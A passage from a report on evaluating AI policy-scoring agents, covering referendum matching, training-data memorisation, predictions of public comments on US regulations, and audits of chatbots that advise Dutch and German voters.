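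The wording of those bills also needs checking. The government publishes each booklet in four languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four on 98% of the votes, while Mistral did so on only 50%.

### When the model may know the result

The models matched between 60.4% and 97.9% of the referendum results. The published figures imply that 26 of the 48 proposals failed, so always voting no would have matched 54%. This nearly even split makes the percentages more informative than those from the DAOs, but a model could still have matched results because they were in its training data.

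GPT-5.4 matched 47 of the 48 results, including 12 of the 13 in which the winning side had 55% or less. A summary of a proposal can hardly show which side of such a close vote will win. News reports about the referendums were probably in the models' training data, and Barmettler calls memory the most serious problem for this comparison. If a model remembers and repeats a share m of the results and has an accuracy of a on the rest, the measured accuracy will be

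m + (1 − m)a.

A model that remembers 60% of the results and correctly predicts 75% of the rest will appear to be right 90% of the time.

To test whether the models were remembering results from their training data, Barmettler compared how well they matched referendums held before and after each model's release. Command A matched 80% of the earlier results and six of the eight later ones. Llama 4 Maverick matched 75% of the earlier results and five of the eight later ones. Neither difference is significant, but the later sample is small, and six matches out of eight are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 97%. The earlier group may also include referendums held after the model's training data ended, which would hide some of the effect of memory. Neither model's overall score was suspiciously high.

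Barmettler argues that memory could not explain the shift towards the centre, because remembering a result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. But memory could explain part of the shift if the electorate usually sided with centrist parties, since a model that repeated the results would then look centrist too. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because DeepSeek V3.2 agreed with Die Mitte on 88% of the votes and with the results on only 70%.

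To prevent recall of the votes, Kreutner and colleagues used Llama models whose stated training cutoff came before the first vote. If that date is right, the models could not have learned the votes in training, though they could still have read about earlier votes on similar proposals. *DAO-AI* reports no comparable check. Its agent could not see the running total, but GPT-4o-mini might have learned the results in training.

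The cleanest way to keep an agent from relying on remembered vote results is to record its scores before people vote. For past proposals, an evaluator can give the model only the title and date, ask for the result, and exclude the proposals on which it confidently answers correctly. Scoring each proposal under two opposed sets of values also helps, because a remembered result is the same under both. It can raise agreement with people but should add little to the difference between the two sets of scores.

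### Public comments on American regulations

Before issuing a regulation, a US federal agency normally publishes a draft and invites comments, and it must respond to the significant ones. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026. They had language models predict the points commenters would make on 558 draft regulations. Another model classified each predicted point as the same as, related to, different from or opposed to points that people had made.

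In this study, precision is the share of the model's points that at least one person also made, and recall is the share of people's points that the model also made. The researchers tested each model without a persona and with seven personas, including a labour union, a company and a private individual. They pooled the points from the seven personas.

| Model | Precision alone | Precision with personas | Recall alone | Recall with personas |
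|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5% | 21.0% | 27.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.6% | 19.8% | 40.4% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 20.3% | 37.8% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 45.6% |

Personas raised recall considerably but barely changed precision. The three OpenAI models wrote more than three times as many points with personas, which gave them more chances to match something people said. Llama wrote about half as many points with personas but still covered more of what people said, so the number of points can't explain its gain.

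A point that no commenter made may still be a good one, so low precision doesn't prove that the models misunderstood the regulations. The main results also lack a human baseline for precision. If one commenter's points matched other people's only 20% of the time, the models' precision would look normal.

The study has a human baseline for agreement. Agreement is the share of "same" judgements among those marked "same" or "opposed", so it measures how often the model takes the same side as people when both address the same point.

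| Whose points | Industry | Advocacy groups | Government | Labour unions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 with personas | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5-mini with personas | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with personas | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
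| Other human commenters | 0.77 | 0.71 | – | – | 0.75 |

The models agreed with commenters less than commenters agreed with one another, and the models usually agreed least with labour unions. But other commenters may not agree with unions much either. According to the paper's main text, the models side with unions even less than other commenters do, but its appendix concludes that the models are no more opposed to unions than other commenters are. The human sample contained only six relevant comparisons for unions, which is too few to settle the question.

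The judge is another source of uncertainty. When Spangher and colleagues had four other models check a sample of its verdicts, they confirmed only 18% to 33% of the "opposed" labels. If three quarters of the "opposed" labels were wrong and all the "same" labels were right, GPT-5-mini's overall agreement would be about 0.85 instead of 0.58, and the human figure would rise too. With two other judges, the gap for unions remained but the ranking of the models changed.

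Pooling the personas also hides how much they changed the models' positions. GPT-5 agreed with unions 76% of the time when writing as the government and 51% when writing as a private individual. The personas had much less effect on which considerations the models raised. A model given a group's persona was hardly more likely to make that group's points than those of other groups.

An agent scoring proposals could fail in the same way. If told to put workers' safety first, it might oppose a weaker safety rule but miss the hazard that workers in the industry would notice. Three quarters of the unions' points concerned safety. Giving GPT-5 relevant facts from comments on other regulations raised its precision from 18.1% to 24.7%, a larger gain than personas produced. An agent may therefore need information about the people a policy affects as well as a set of values.

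### Records as a source of proposals

Public records contain far more real proposals than any panel could score, with technical detail and competing arguments that invented examples often lack. The votes on these proposals are less useful as reference scores, because members may follow their party or know facts that the proposal leaves out. In legislatures such as Chile's Constitutional Convention, they may also vote tactically.

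An agent that matches recorded votes more closely can be worse at scoring proposals by a set of values. Suppose that members always vote with their party, and that the party line agrees with their stated values on 80% of proposals. An agent that applies those values perfectly will match 80% of the votes, while one that ignores them and knows only the party line will match every vote.

A council could instead take its test proposals from the records and have a panel score them under the council's own value set. The recorded votes would help it choose a mix of routine and contested proposals, so that an agent can't score well by approving everything. Public comments could supply a checklist of considerations for each proposal. An evaluator could then check whether an agent based a low rating for household cost on the families who would pay, or only on a guess that people would object.

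## Audits of chatbots that match voters to parties

Before an election, many Europeans use a voting aid, a website that asks for their views on a few dozen policy statements and shows which parties agree with them most. Some voters now ask a chatbot instead. In a Dutch survey described by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

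Matching voters to parties resembles policy scoring because the chatbot uses the voter's answers as the set of values and judges which party's programme fits them best. The same chatbot has to serve supporters of every party, so an audit can show whether it applies some sets of values well and others hardly at all.

### The Dutch test of October 2025

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Dutch data protection authority, summarises a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat shortly before the general election of 29 October. The authority built fictitious voter profiles from StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established voting aids with 30 questions each. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports 1,500 profiles, which would be 100 for each of the 15 parties then in parliament. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien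 (2025), in *Fact check*, give 200 per party. Both figures would be right if the authority built 1,500 profiles from each aid.

Each profile represented a typical voter for one party, and the chatbots had to name the three parties that best matched it. Under the strictest definition, an answer is correct only if it puts the voter's party first. A looser definition would accept that party anywhere among the three. The authority's main figures are about first choices.

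In over 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly.

Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) compares the 56% with the two parties' combined 36% in the polls. But the profiles were spread across parties and did not mirror the electorate. If every party had the same number of profiles, the two parties should have come first in 2 out of 15 cases, or 13%. At least 43% of all first choices would then have wrongly gone to one of these two parties, so the chatbots would have been right at most 57% of the time. The chatbot that chose the two parties in over 80% of cases would have been right at most 33% of the time.

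The profiles did influence the answers. According to Firstpost, the chatbots mostly sent progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and right-leaning ones to the PVV. IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* describes a small test by the radio station BNR in which the chatbot knew nothing about the voter. When 47 employees asked for one party that would be good for the Netherlands, ChatGPT named the centrist party D66 three quarters of the time. In the authority's test, where the chatbots had profiles, D66 came first much less often than the two dominant parties. The chatbots seem to have used the profiles to tell left from right but made little use of the other details.

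Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a chatbot may pick whichever party on the voter's side seems a safe choice, and may fail to distinguish between parties with similar views. Large parties also appear more often in the models' training text. But the chatbots recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often, so a party's prominence can't fully explain the recommendations.

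### Recall for each value set

A confusion matrix shows which wrong answers an agent gave in place of the correct ones. It has a row for each correct answer and a column for each answer the agent gave. In this invented example, a chatbot advises 100 voters, most of whom best match one of two large parties.

| Best match | Large left | Small left | Large right | Small right | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
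| Large left (40 voters) | 38 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 95% |
| Small left (10 voters) | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Large right (40 voters) | 2 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 95% |
| Small right (10 voters) | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0% |

The chatbot is right for 76 of the 100 voters and picks the correct side of politics for 94, yet it never recommends either small party. Recall exposes this, because it is calculated separately for each row:

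recall for a value set = (correct answers under that value set) / (all cases under that value set).

The average of the four recalls is 47.5%. It gives every value set the same weight, however few people hold it, while overall accuracy does not. With 25 voters per party and the same recalls, overall accuracy would also be 47.5%. Testing equal numbers of profiles for each party therefore reveals a failure that overall accuracy on a representative sample of voters might hide.

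The columns show the precision of each recommendation, or how often it is right. The chatbot recommends the large left party to 50 people and is right about 38 of them, a precision of 76%. An agent that recommended the small left party to everyone would have perfect recall for that party but a precision of only 10%.

A fund that offers investors several voting policies could make the same calculation. If 5% of investors choose a faith-based policy, an agent could vote wrongly under that policy every time and still be right for 95% of investors. With many policies, even the average recall can hide the problem, because nine recalls of 100% and one of 0% average 90%. The fund should therefore also report the lowest recall.

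### How far to trust a voting aid

A voting aid needs each party's position on each statement and a formula for comparing those positions with the voter's. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat gets the positions from the parties, which receive the statements in advance and answer "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025, *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*). Voters choose from the same answers and can give double weight to the statements that matter most to them. Other systems use experts to place the parties on scales. The two methods can put a party in different places, because a party might describe its policies more attractively than an expert would.

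The matching formula also affects the result. StemWijzer compares answers statement by statement. Kieskompas reduces the 30 answers to a position on two axes, left–right and progressive–conservative, according to a citizen's letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate. An invented case with two statements per axis shows how much the two methods' results can differ.

| | Higher minimum wage | Higher top tax rate | More refugees | Legal cannabis |
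|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Party P | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Party Q | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Party P agrees with the voter on three statements and Party Q on none. But if "yes" counts as one step to the left on the first two statements and one step towards the progressive end on the others, the voter's answers cancel out on both axes, and so do Party Q's. The voter and Party Q are then at the same point in the centre of the map, and Party P is further away. Such an extreme result is unlikely with 15 statements per axis, but voters with mixed views could still get different advice from the two aids.

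The authority's press release doesn't give the rate at which StemWijzer and Kieskompas disagree. Without that rate, we can't say how much error to allow a chatbot on ordinary voters. Similarly, an agent's agreement with a panel is hard to judge without knowing how closely people agree with one another. An evaluator could measure how often the two voting aids agree on the test profiles, then allow the chatbot's agreement with them to be lower by a margin fixed in advance.

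The allowance for differences between voting aids should be close to zero for profiles that copy a party's own answers, because any formula that counts agreements will rank that party first unless another party gave identical answers. Those differences therefore can't explain why the chatbots failed to recommend BBB or the CDA to voters whose answers matched the party's exactly.

### Gemini and 6,022 German voters

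*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, November 2026), a German study, used real people instead of constructed profiles. It gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election. Each person had placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, and had rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. Gemini had to name the party each person should vote for.

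The reference was a formula that imitates a voting aid. It measures the fit between a voter and party j as

fitⱼ = −Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|,

where xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is the party's position according to a survey of experts, and wᵢ is the importance of the issue to the voter. For a voter at 9 on immigration who gives it an importance of 5, a party at 7 loses 10 points and a party at 10 loses 5. The formula recommends the party that loses the fewest points in total.

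Gemini chose the same party as the formula for 68% of voters. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29%, compared with 19% or 20% under the formula, so at least three in ten of its AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with another party. It recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% under the formula, so it identified at most about 40% of the voters whom the formula matched with that party. As in the Dutch test, most errors stayed on the same side of the left-right divide. The additional AfD recommendations went mainly to voters whom the formula matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and most of Die Linke's voters were matched with the centre-left SPD instead.

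A model's own political opinions poorly predict this kind of error. When Dormuth and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models for their own views on the Wahl-O-Mat's statements, the answers agreed with the Greens 79% of the time on average and with the AfD 28%. If models pulled voters towards opinions like these, they should recommend the AfD too rarely. Gemini recommended it too often, although Gemini is a different model and may have different opinions. The Swiss models' questionnaire answers also poorly predicted their referendum votes.

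Atkinson and Saproza also compared Gemini's recommendations with the parties people had actually voted for. By the formula's measure, voting as Gemini recommended would have given just over half of these voters a better fit, about 12% a worse one, and the rest an equally good one. The average gain equaled being about 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. Gains were largest among people with little education or little interest in politics.

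This comparison favours Gemini, because the formula counts only the three issues Gemini saw, while real voters also consider candidates, other policies and a party's record. It therefore doesn't show that Gemini is better than people at matching values to parties. To test that, the study would need people to read a stranger's answers on the three issues and choose a party for that stranger.

Some of the 32% of mismatches may also be unimportant. With only three issues, two parties can fit a voter almost equally well, and the voter then loses little by choosing the second-best. Atkinson and Saproza therefore calculate how much fit each voter loses by following Gemini instead of the formula. Reporting that loss for each party alongside recall would show whether Die Linke's natural voters were sent to a close substitute or to a party they mostly disagree with.

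### Supplied documents and newer models

Gemini had to rely on its own knowledge of where the parties stood, so it could have failed because it misplaced a party or because it weighed the issues wrongly. Giving a chatbot the parties' programmes should make it less likely to misplace them. Dormuth and colleagues tested two German tools, Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE, that search the programmes for relevant passages and pass them to a language model. They asked the tools where five parties stood on the Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements, using two wordings, and compared the answers with the parties' own.

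Wahl.Chat differed from the parties in 25% of cases. It gave the opposite position in 5.5% of cases, and in the other mismatches either the tool or the party was neutral. Some of these milder mismatches may come from the documents rather than the model, because a party can answer a Wahl-O-Mat question about a subject that its programme doesn't mention.

WAHLWEISE differed in 54% of cases, and its answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. For 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement, it answered "agree" or "neutral" when given three options, but "disagree" when asked only whether the party agreed. It also answered that the SPD took no clear position on military aid to Ukraine, although the party's programme explicitly supports it. The tool probably failed to find the passage or to use it. Supplying documents doesn't guarantee that a model will use them correctly. But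 the study can't show whether the documents helped, because the researchers didn't test a model without them on the same questions.

Tools built for the 2026 Dutch municipal elections had similar problems. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)* (2026) records the interior minister's answers to parliament about complaints that such tools had recommended parties that didn't exist. The minister wrote that the tools' answers remained unreliable even under very strict instructions, but gave no error rates. The developer of keus.nl, a tool that ran on Anthropic's Claude, took it offline.

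The Dutch authority also tested general chatbots again before those elections, this time including Claude. Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a post on a software company's blog, reports that under 1% of recommendations named a specific local party. This is a column total in the confusion matrix, so it has to be compared with the share of profiles that fitted a local party best. If that share was 30%, recall for local parties was at most about 3%. If it was only 2%, recall could have been as high as 50%.

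These results don't show how much newer models have improved, because each study used different parties, questions and reference answers. Gemini's 68% in Germany is higher than the 57% limit calculated for the Dutch chatbots, but Gemini had only seven parties to choose from instead of 15. A direct comparison would require running the 2025 Dutch profiles on current models, once with only the voter's answers and once with every party's positions added to the prompt. If recall for the small parties rose sharply in the second run, the models' main weakness would be their knowledge of the parties. If it stayed near zero, the models would be failing to apply the voter's values even when given the parties' positions.
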